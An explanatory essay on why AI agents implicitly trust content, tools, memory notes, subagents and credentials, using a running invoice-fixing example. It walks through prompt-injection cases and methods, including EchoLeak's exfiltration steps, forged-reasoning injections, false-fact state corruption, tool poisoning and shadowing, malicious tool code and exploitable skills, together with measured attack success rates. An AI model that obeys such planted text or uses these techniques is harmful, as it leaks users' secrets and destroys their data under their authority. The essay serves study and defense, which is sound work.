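# What AI agents trust without checking: content, tools, memory, subagents and credentials

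## How an agent works and what it means for it to trust something

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads some input, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it has nothing left to do. By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, lets it edit files, search the web or send email. The harness assembles the text the model reads, runs the tool calls it produces and stores what has to last from one step to the next. Anthropic's glossary describes its coding agent in these terms: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

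During a task, an agent relies on the content it reads, its tools, notes from earlier work, reports from other agents and the access its user has given it. Often nothing checks any of these before the agent acts. Whether this is a flaw in how people build agents, and whether it is one flaw or five separate ones, depends on what it means for software to trust something.

Suppose a programmer at a small firm asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some invoices a cent too high. The agent first reads a customer's description of the bug in the firm's public issue tracker. It calls one tool to fetch issues and another to run commands on the programmer's machine. It loads notes from its earlier sessions, including one that the cloud folder named "scratch" holds only test files and that the agent may empty it before a test run. To find every place where the code rounds a price, it starts a subagent,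 a second agent that does this part of the task and reports back. It also holds a cloud token, a string of characters that lets whoever presents it act on the firm's cloud account. The programmer created the token so that the agent could upload test files, but the token also permits deletion.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the programmer's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as fetching the invoice issue. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle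 ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tool calls. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a single request.

Everything the model takes into account at a given step is in this one growing sequence of text, called the context window. Its length is limited, so during long tasks the harness makes room by compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost during compaction. If the programmer began by telling the agent to leave the customer archive alone, that instruction may be gone two hours later.

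What the agent relies on enters the loop at different points. The prompt includes each tool's name, written description and parameters from the start, and a tool's results enter each time it returns them. Saved notes also load early. At the start of each session, Claude Code reads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes, whichever comes first. The customer's issue and every file the agent opens arrive later, as the output of tool calls. The subagent's tool calls stay in its own context window, and the calling agent receives a summary, so it reads that the code rounds prices in two places without seeing the search behind that finding.

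The cloud token does not have to appear in the context window. *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools, reports that agents' credentials are commonly stored in a settings file on the device, and that a tool inherits the agent's access to the file system, including those credentials. The token takes effect when a command runs, regardless of what text led the model to request that command.

Agents reach many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Under the current specification, a host can run several clients, which exchange requests with servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Architecture*). In the invoice example, the host is the coding agent's application, and the server is a program, perhaps from another company, that gives the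 agent access to the issue tracker. A server can offer data, message templates and functions for the model to execute, and Model Context Protocol (2025) acknowledges that these capabilities come through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths". The harness may have little control over what the server does. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, but Bolin states that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

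The issue, the tool description and the saved note all reach the model as text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) treats this as the fundamental security weakness of language models, because there is no rigorous way to separate instructions from data and anything the model reads could therefore be an instruction. The harness does label the text. In Codex, each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have, and a tool's output carries a mark that ties it to the call that produced it. But the mark doesn't show who wrote the content, so an issue from a colleague and one from a stranger look alike when they come back through the same call. A harness may also add a note that such text is for information only, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat it that way.

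A stranger can therefore use a public issue to ask the agent to send the firm's private keys to some website, and the agent may comply. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack is indirect because the attacker never addresses the agent through the user's channel.

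### Trusted and trustworthy

In ordinary speech trust is an attitude, and it is hard to say whether a language model has attitudes. Computer security has an older, narrower definition that avoids this question. *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces its history. In the early years of the field, a trusted component was one whose failure could break the system's security, and a trustworthy component was one that came with evidence that this would not happen. Gollmann writes that trusted components "are those that can hurt you". A component can be trusted without being trustworthy. The notes file in the invoice example may be one such component, because the agent empties a folder based on a line in the file, and nobody has any particular reason to think that line is still true.

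Gollmann thought the word "trust" so overloaded that most research would do better without it. For example, programmers came to call code "trusted" when it ran with many privileges, which listeners can easily mistake for praise of the code. Work on agents has the same ambiguity. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) divides the tools that fetch data into trusted ones, which the system's owner fully controls, and untrusted ones, whose data outsiders may influence. This sorts the tools by trustworthiness, or at least by one reason for it. In the older sense, an agent trusts the public issue tracker as soon as it acts on what a customer wrote there, however little anyone controls the tracker.

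We can also use the older sense to define implicit trust as reliance on an input or a permission that no part of the system has checked for the specific use being made of it. A check for one use often does not cover another. The issue tracker may have verified the customer's email address, but that does not establish whether the customer may direct commands on the programmer's machine. The cloud service verifies on every request that the token is genuine, but it cannot tell whether this particular deletion has anything to do with invoices.

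An agent can rely on a claim, an instruction or an access right, and each needs a different check. For security purposes, an agent believes a claim when its later actions depend on the claim being true. It obeys an instruction when the instruction determines what it does next. It uses an access right when its action succeeds only because of a permission it holds. Checking a claim means looking for evidence that it is true, checking an instruction means finding out whether its writer has the authority to give it, and checking the use of an access right means finding out whether that use fits the purpose for which someone granted it. The customer may be the best possible witness to what the invoice showed and still have no authority to tell the agent to run anything, and the programmer can be wrong about which function is at fault despite having full authority to give orders.

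*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, similarly divides an agent's operation into forming beliefs, generating intentions and granting permissions. This division follows the order of events within a step and shows how one form of reliance leads to another. A stranger may cause the same deletion without issuing a command, by falsely stating that the project's maintainers always clear the archive before testing a fix. A filter that looks for imperative sentences would miss this statement.

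An assumption can belong to the user, the developers, the harness or the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives an example of the user's assumptions. When an agent reports three emails from Alice about a deadline, the user trusts that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that "about the deadline" accurately describes the subject lines. The developers who built the agent may assume that only the agent and its user will ever write to the notes file. A harness assumes something if its code gives safe results only when that thing is true. The model's assumptions are tendencies from training, such as complying with requests that appear in a tool's output. These assumptions can differ. A model may disregard a planted command that the harness would have run without checking. Or the harness may ask for approval, and the user may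 give it because they suppose the agent had its reasons.

One can tell what an agent trusts from its code and behavior, without a theory of what goes on inside the model. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of trust on how the software around the model treats a piece of content, and the same approach works for notes, reports and tokens. One can read the harness's code to see under what role a text enters the context window and whether a command the model requests must pass any check before it runs. One can also change the input and see whether the action changes. If a false line in the notes leads the agent to empty the wrong folder, the system trusted that line, whatever the model would have said about it if asked. A model that has learned to ignore commands in tool output does perform a kind of check. The same tests can reveal it, but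 they show a success rate over many trials, not a guarantee.

### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing legitimate access at someone else's prompting long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler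 passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy then has trouble identifying the faulty part. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, someone with proper access to SYSX might even want output there, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it. Hardy concludes that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who started it and the licence from Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one a given write should use.

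Tymshare first addressed the problem with a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user without access to the billing records would have had no capability for them to give.

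An agent is a deputy in the same position as the compiler, but it is more exposed to its input. The compiler took one file name from its user, and fixed code determined what it did with the name. The agent takes whole paragraphs from people who are not its users, and those paragraphs can influence both which operation it performs and what it performs it on. We don't need to know what the compiler believed to see that Tymshare's system trusted the file name, and the same is true of the agent and the issue.

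The compiler's licence was an example of ambient authority, which is access that applies to everything a program does, whoever prompted the particular action. The program only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the action because of who is running the program. Unix and Windows treat most programs this way. A program starts with all the rights of the user who launched it and cannot set some of them aside for particular purposes. Coding agents get their rights in the same way. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In the invoice example, the cloud service receives a valid token and a request to delete, and nothing in the request shows whether it originated with the programmer, the customer's issue or an old note. Shi and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent with permission to read email can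 use that same permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against current agents comes down to four premises.

1. Agents rely on the content they read, on their tools, on their saved notes, on their subagents and on the credentials they hold.
2. In default designs, nothing checks these things for the use that the agent makes of them.
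3. Any of them can be hostile, and any of them can be simply wrong.
4. The agent acts with its user's authority.

So harm can result even when nobody has broken into any component. Suppose a stranger's comment on the invoice issue leads the agent to delete the customer archive. The tracker stored the comment as intended, the MCP server returned it accurately, the harness appended it to the prompt, the model produced a plausible next command, the machine ran the command, and the cloud service accepted a genuine token. An investigator who examined these parts one at a time would find no intrusion, and the log would show an authorized request from the firm's own account. How often such harm occurs depends on how often models follow instructions in such text, which only experiments can determine.

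The harm can also happen without an attacker. The note about the "scratch" folder may have been accurate when the agent wrote it in spring. If the accounts department has since started keeping its exports there, the agent will still follow the note and empty the folder on the next test run.

The claim about default designs is the easiest to dispute, because agents do ship with safeguards. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In Auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Anthropic has made Auto the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from version 2.1.283 on. These safeguards check the action, but they do not establish who wrote the issue or whether the note about the folder still holds. A classifier may well stop a command that deletes a customer archive, but it has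 much less evidence of risk when a command empties a folder that the agent's own notes describe as disposable. The premise is therefore well supported as a claim about inputs, but weaker if it is taken to mean that agents run without any checks.

Agents also vary in how much authority they have. *Agentic AI and Security* reported in October 2025 that most tools of this type have full access to the user's machine by default, with imperfect attempts to block risky behaviour. A sandbox, or a token that permits only uploads, would limit the agent to part of its user's authority and so reduce the harm it could do. But somebody has to choose these limits before the work begins, when it is still unclear what the task will need. Shi and colleagues trace the basic difficulty to this early choice, because the permissions then stay fixed while the agent's reliability changes with whatever it has just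 read.

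## Content: text that is read as instruction or as fact

Much of what an agent reads during a task was written by people its user doesn't know. Some of that text contains instructions, and some contains only false claims. These need different checks, so a defense that stops an agent from following strangers' instructions may do little to stop it from believing their false claims.

### How a model tells whose words it is reading

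A language model receives its context window as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness adds tags that label each stretch of text as coming from the system (meaning the developers), the user, the model or a tool, but these tags are tokens in the same sequence. Database software solved a similar problem by letting a program send a command separately from the values a customer typed in, so the database never interprets those values as commands. Language models have no such separate channel. They learn from training examples to treat text between tool tags as information rather than instructions, but nothing in their design guarantees that they will do so with the next web page.

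Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models use role tags to identify the role of a text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier, which they call a role probe, could learn only the tags' effect on the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent with all the tags removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. The tags made almost no difference to the model's internal state, which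 followed the style of the text instead.

For agents, the important case is a command that sounds like the user's but arrives in a tool's output. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations, put the users' messages inside tool tags and ran them through four open-weight models. The probes still rated the messages 76 to 88 percent likely to be user text, and never more than 20 percent likely to be tool output. The activations also marked tokens less strongly as system text the further they were from the start of the sequence, which may be why developers' instructions have less effect as they get longer.

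To test whether a misleading internal state changes what an agent does, the same researchers hid one fixed command, to upload a file of secrets, in web pages that an agent had to summarize. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates, some of which stated that what followed came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2 percent of the time when the command scored as least user-like on the probe and 70 percent of the time when it scored as most user-like. The command's content cannot explain this gap because it never changed.

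They also added forged reasoning written in the style of the target model's own. In the web page task, a plain planted command succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model but one, where it reached 26 percent. With forged reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70 percent. In a related test with harmful chat requests, an absurd justification (the user is wearing a green shirt) worked about as often as a plausible one, which suggests the models did not evaluate the argument. Rewriting the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's style cut success from 61 to 10 percent.

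This is good evidence about the models in the study, but the probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a larger model might represent the source of a text more reliably. The commercial models tested with forged reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini and the GPT-5 family, now have successors. Nobody outside the companies can run the probes on current commercial models, because the probes need access to the models' activations.

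Someone with that access can also trace an action back to the text that led to it. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Its system, AttnLocate, finds the text that led to a given tool call, looks up who supplied it, and flags the call if the supplier lacks the authority for it, whether or not the text looks malicious. Across ten agent configurations, AttnLocate caught 93.4 percent of unauthorized calls and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of legitimate ones. At that rate, a long task with 200 legitimate calls would set off about 13 false alarms.

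### Text the agent obeys

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is one of the best-known cases of an agent product following a stranger's instructions. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft has repaired the flaw, and Aim Security, which found it, published the steps of the attack in June 2025.

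1. The attacker sent an ordinary email to an employee. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let them through.
2. Later the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's mailbox and files for relevant text, retrieved the attacker's email among the results, and placed it in the context window next to internal documents.
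3. The model followed the email's instructions. It took sensitive material from the context window and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites, but the attacker had used a way of writing links that the filter did not recognize.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from elsewhere on request, so the data reached the attacker's server.

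Like Hardy's compiler, Copilot had legitimate access but took direction from someone who did not. It was allowed to read the internal documents because the employee was. Microsoft had built several checks, but each covered a narrower case than the one that arose. The first screened for text addressed to an AI, the second for links in the usual form, and the third for unfamiliar addresses. None tested whether the sender of an email should be able to decide what Copilot wrote in its answer.

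An attacker can also leave instructions on a public page for any agent that visits. In April 2026, Google's security researchers reported on a search for such text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Most of it was fairly harmless, such as jokes, hints for AI summarizers, attempts to make a site rank better in AI answers, and requests that agents stay away. A smaller group of pages tried to steal data or make an agent destroy files. These attempts were mostly crude, but the group grew between late 2025 and early 2026. An agent that browses the open web is therefore likely to encounter planted instructions eventually, but unlikely to find a skilled attack on any given page. Common Crawl doesn't include private mailboxes, so the search could not have found targeted attacks like EchoLeak.

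*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, classifies the ways online material can work against an agent that reads it. One of its six categories, content injection, covers commands placed where a person would not see them, such as in a page's underlying code. Another, semantic manipulation, covers slanted or misleading wording that skews the agent's reasoning without giving it a command. The classification treats misleading statements as a separate kind of attack from hidden commands, but it doesn't measure how often either works.

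### False facts with no instruction in them

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The delivery platform lists Honest Bowl at 4.5 and Attacker Noodles at 3.9, and each restaurant can edit the descriptive tags on its own entry. If the owner of Attacker Noodles writes a command in its tags to ignore all other restaurants, a guardrail (here a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's request) blocks the order. If the owner instead writes that the platform now rates the restaurant 4.9, the agent orders from it and the guardrail approves the order, because the user did ask for the highest-rated restaurant.

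Kariyappa and colleagues call this state corruption. The attacker changes the agent's picture of its surroundings, and the agent draws the harmful conclusion itself. In their account, the fault is that the source lacks authority over the claim. A restaurant's tags may describe its food, but they cannot establish the platform's rating, even if the rating they give is true. The check therefore doesn't require finding out whether the claim is true. They contrast this check with Schlichtkrull's *Attacks by Content* (2025), which has research agents compare a retrieved document with other evidence and judge which sources to believe.

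PIPES examines a tool's response before it enters the context window. It divides the response into units, such as one field of a record or one email. A language model then checks whether each unit fits what one would expect to find in that place and whether it conflicts with information from a more authoritative source. A unit does not fail just because its source is untrusted, so customer reviews and strangers' emails can still get through.

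When a tool returns records with fixed fields, its developer can specify in advance who controls each field and what it may contain. Ordinary code checks the numeric and multiple-choice fields, and the language model uses them as a reference when assessing the free text. In the noodle example, the platform's numerical rating contradicts the claim in the tags. An email could be about almost anything, so PIPES determines what it should contain from what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the inbox to get a GitHub login code, the email should contain a code, and the mail application should have verified GitHub as the sender. In the invoice example, the customer's issue may report what the customer's invoice showed, but a customer has no authority to set the firm's pricing policy. If the issue states that the firm has decided to round all prices up, the agent could write the error into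 the code permanently, even though the statement contains no command.

The researchers tested PIPES on 195 attack cases from two benchmarks. VitaBench simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. AgentDyn has shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. In each case the attacker controlled one piece of one tool response and had ten attempts to cause a specific wrong action. The attacker was a language model. After each failure it received the agent's reasoning and the defense's reasoning and verdict, then wrote a new text. The table shows the results with Google's Gemma 4 31B as the agent, averaged over each benchmark's three domains. PromptArmor removes planted instructions from tool responses. DRIFT also removes them, and uses a plan to limit the agent's later actions. The task score measures how well the agent did its work when nobody attacked it.

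| Defense | Attacks that succeeded, VitaBench | Task score, VitaBench | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn | Task score, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Action guardrail | 38.6% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor | 19.1% | 85.8% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT | 17.9% | 84.4% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
| PIPES | 2.8% | 85.0% | 1.7% | 100.0% |

Across both benchmarks, PIPES reduced the attack success rate from 84.7 to 2.3 percent. The action guardrail did well on AgentDyn, though it somewhat impaired the agent's ordinary work, but it let through more than a third of the attacks on VitaBench. This would be expected if many of those attacks made the wrong action look right.

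The VitaBench cases somewhat favor PIPES, however, because the researchers discarded any case in which ordinary content that belonged in the field could have led to the wrong action. Every remaining attack had to make the field convey something that didn't belong there, which is what PIPES detects. PIPES limits what each source can make the agent believe, but the agent still trusts the source within those limits. A restaurant that describes a spicy dish as mild stays within its role, and Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that a false value may pass if it fits expectations, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more authoritative. They leave attacks through several fields at once, and attacks that compromise the tool itself, to future work.

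### Whether training removes the problem

Models learn from examples to treat tool output as information, so this weakness may be temporary if better examples can teach them to do it reliably. Developers have worked on this since at least 2024, when Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which the developers' instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything that arrives through a tool. Training rewards the model for following lower-ranked instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones and for ignoring those that conflict. The early results were mixed. In later studies, which Ye and colleagues review, moving the same instruction from one role to another often didn't change the model's output.

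Recent models resist planted instructions much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 ran as a browser agent. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes,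 but cautions that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

These large improvements show that training helps. But the figures come from a developer testing its own product and its competitors', and training provides only part of the protection. VentureBeat reports from the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026 that attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5 percent of the time with extended reasoning turned on and no protection beyond the model's training. Anthropic's additional safeguards, which run outside the model, reduced this to 0.5 percent. Companies also test different things. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has a single section on injection, which covers known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services.

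A low score may mean less if the test uses known attacks. Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model could resist a planted command. It could recognize that the command comes from a web page and ignore it however it is phrased, or it could recognize a familiar attack, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. The second method fails against unfamiliar attacks. It also causes problems for users, because a model that treats all upload requests as suspect will treat legitimate ones the same way. Ye and colleagues conclude that current defenses rely on this kind of memorization. Their experiments support that conclusion for the models they examined, but the results so far for the newest models are compatible with either explanation.

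Attackers who adapt to a defense test it harder than a fixed list of attacks does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defenses against injections and related attacks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Using attacks designed for each defense, the researchers got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Human testers also succeeded, and Ye and colleagues cite the study as finding that people routinely reach 100 percent against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. The study shows that a near-zero score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of what a determined person could do, though it predates Opus 5 and so doesn't show that Opus 5 would fail in the same way. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

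### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose a stranger keeps opening issues in the invoice project's public tracker, each with a new planted instruction, and the agent reads them all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 0.2 percent success rate measured for Opus 5, that chance is about 3 percent after 15 attempts, about 50 percent after 346, and about 86 percent after 1,000. Repeated attempts can therefore be worthwhile for the attacker if each takes little effort and success gives access to a firm's cloud account.

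However, published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model at three numbers of attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
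|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower because situations differ. Suppose a model always fails in 5 of 100 test scenarios and never in the other 95. In a randomly chosen scenario, the attack then has a 5 percent chance of success, whether the attacker makes one attempt or a hundred. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence between attempts. The formula therefore overstates the danger when an attacker repeats similar attempts in the same situation, but 63 percent after 100 attempts is still far higher than 4.7 percent.

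Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, as the attacking model did in the PIPES tests, so the probability of success rises with each attempt. Many firms also run the same model. If 10,000 firms have agents that read the same poisoned page, an average attack success rate of 0.2 percent could mean that the page works on 20 of them, or that one text in 500 works on nearly all of them. An attacker can test texts on their own copy of the agent until they find that one, then publish it.

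Readers of a system card need to know what its percentages count. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic calls injection "far from a solved problem" and reports that 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the percentage is a share of all attacks. Each figure in the chart is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4 percent is about 30 to 45 successes. These could all belong to one badly protected environment or be spread over most of the environments. Even a score of zero on the 129 browser scenarios would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter. Attackers do not choose their scenarios at random, so that limit may not hold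 in practice.

These system card figures all concern planted instructions. The PIPES tests give some idea of how a recent model copes when attackers can also use false facts. Without any defense, an average of 6.7 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna on AgentDyn, compared with 36.5 percent on VitaBench, where the wrong actions were small changes such as a different date, quantity or address. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. But it is hard to see how a model could learn to ignore factual claims the way it can learn to ignore commands, because an agent that orders food has to act on what restaurants say about their dishes, and an agent that fixes invoices has to act on what customers say about their bills.

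## Tools: descriptions, results and installed skills

The experiments on false facts assumed that the tool worked properly and only the text it fetched was suspect. But an agent also acts as if the tool's description is honest, its code does only what the description says, and its result is true. Any of these can be false while the other two hold. A tool for adding numbers can add them correctly while its description tells the agent to hand over a private key. A currency converter can have an innocent description and return the right rate while its code sends the user's passwords to a stranger. A sales database that nobody has reason to suspect can return a total that leaves out half the rows. Inspecting the adding tool's code, reading the converter's description or vetting the company behind the database would not reveal these problems.

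### Descriptions that contain instructions

A tool's description is supposed to influence the agent, because it explains what the tool is for and how to call it. The harness puts the full description into the context window, while the user often sees only a short label. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this difference, and named the attack tool poisoning. Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, connected the coding agent Cursor to a server with a tool that added two numbers and also accepted a piece of text as a side note. The tool's code was a single line that returned the correct sum, but its description contained instructions to read a settings file and a private key from the user's machine, put their contents in the side note, and talk to the user about arithmetic in the meantime. The agent followed these instructions.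 Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the key.

A malicious tool can cause harm even if the agent never calls it. Invariant Labs next connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a second server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description included a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to one address, which was the attacker's. When the user asked the agent to email somebody else, the agent sent the message to the attacker. This attack, called shadowing, works because all the descriptions share one context window, so text from one server can change how the agent uses a tool from another. In the invoice example, a weather tool that the programmer installed months ago could change what the agent does with the issue tracker, and the log would show only calls to the issue tracker. Simon Willison, a programmer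 who writes about language models, saw these attacks as another case of the confused deputy, in which the adding tool had no access to the user's email but could direct an agent that did.

A description can also change after the user has approved it. Some clients ask for approval only at installation, and Invariant Labs warned that a server could send a harmful description after that. It proposed that clients store a hash of the description (a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does) and reject any description that no longer matches. This would detect a change, but it cannot show that the original description was trustworthy. And if the tool runs on someone else's server, the code there can change while the description stays the same.

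Under the protocol's 2025 specification, developers should treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification cannot enforce this, and each client decides which servers to trust. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what clients do. In 2026 they audited the source code of 11 open-source agents to see how they handled skills, which, like tools, reach the model through a name and a description. Four of the agents neutralized special characters in these fields, which keeps a description from breaking out of its place in the list but does nothing about its content. None of the 11 could determine, just before running a tool call, whether its arguments came from a skill or from the user.

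Invariant Labs gave no success rates for its attacks, and models have since become much better at resisting planted instructions. But a model cannot simply ignore all instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain them too. For example, an address checker's description might reasonably include an instruction to call the tool before sending any email.

### Code that does more than the description says

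*MalTool* examines tools whose descriptions look innocent but whose code is harmful. The researchers listed 13 harmful behaviors, such as sending files to an outside address, deleting database records, encrypting the agent's files and using up the processor. They had language models write 100 tools for each behavior. A test program ran every candidate against dummy files and accounts, and accepted it only if the harm occurred and the code differed enough from earlier tools. Safety training did not prevent commercial models from producing working malicious tools, which cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents each on average.

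The researchers then inserted the harmful functions into 5,727 real tools from public catalogs, in code that runs whenever an agent calls the tool. They ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, and every one still did its advertised job while also carrying out the harmful function.

An agent that calls such a tool sees very little sign of the harm, because the description matches the task, the result is correct, and the harm happens on the user's machine without appearing in the context window. Training a model to resist planted instructions would not help, because the attack doesn't use any. The study shows how cheaply someone could produce such tools, but it doesn't measure how many are in circulation.

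### Installed skills

A skill is an installable package of instructions, code and other resources that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Its central file, SKILL.md, has a name and description that the agent sees in advance, and a body that it reads when a task seems to match. By installing a skill, the user has already decided that the agent should follow its text, which isn't the case for a web page. But installing it doesn't settle which of the agent's powers the skill's author may use.

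Wang and colleagues built TrustProbe, a five-step testing system, to find out how far a skill's text can reach in the 11 agents they audited.

1. TrustProbe searches the agent's source code for sensitive functions, such as those that run commands, open files or contact network addresses, and traces backward through the code that calls them. This produced 1,566 possible paths.
2. For each path, a language model writes a plausible skill, and TrustProbe places a unique marker in a field that the skill's author would control.
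3. TrustProbe installs the skill through the agent's normal mechanism, starts a new session and records every sensitive call with its arguments.
4. If the marker does not arrive, a language model revises the skill according to where the attempt stalled. The paths to each sensitive function share up to eight such rounds or 15 minutes.
5. TrustProbe counts a vulnerability only if the sensitive function ran along the expected path with the marker among its arguments, and if separate evidence confirms a harmful effect, such as a disclosed file, a changed test file or a request that reached the researchers' own server.

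TrustProbe found 104 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every agent. Of these, 49 let the skill's author choose a command for the agent to run. Another 27 disclosed files, 22 modified files, five sent network requests and one injected code. The researchers repeated the tests with no skill installed, pasting the body of each skill into an ordinary user message instead. They also repeated them with the skill installed and the agent switched to its strictest usable approval settings.

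| Agent | Exploitable through an installed skill | Exploitable as a direct prompt | Exploitable under strict approval settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 1 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Pochi | 13 | 9 | no approval layer |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 | 0 |
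| DB-GPT | 1 | 0 | no approval layer |
| Agent Zero | 1 | 1 | no approval layer |
| Total | 104 | 33 | 31 of 89 |

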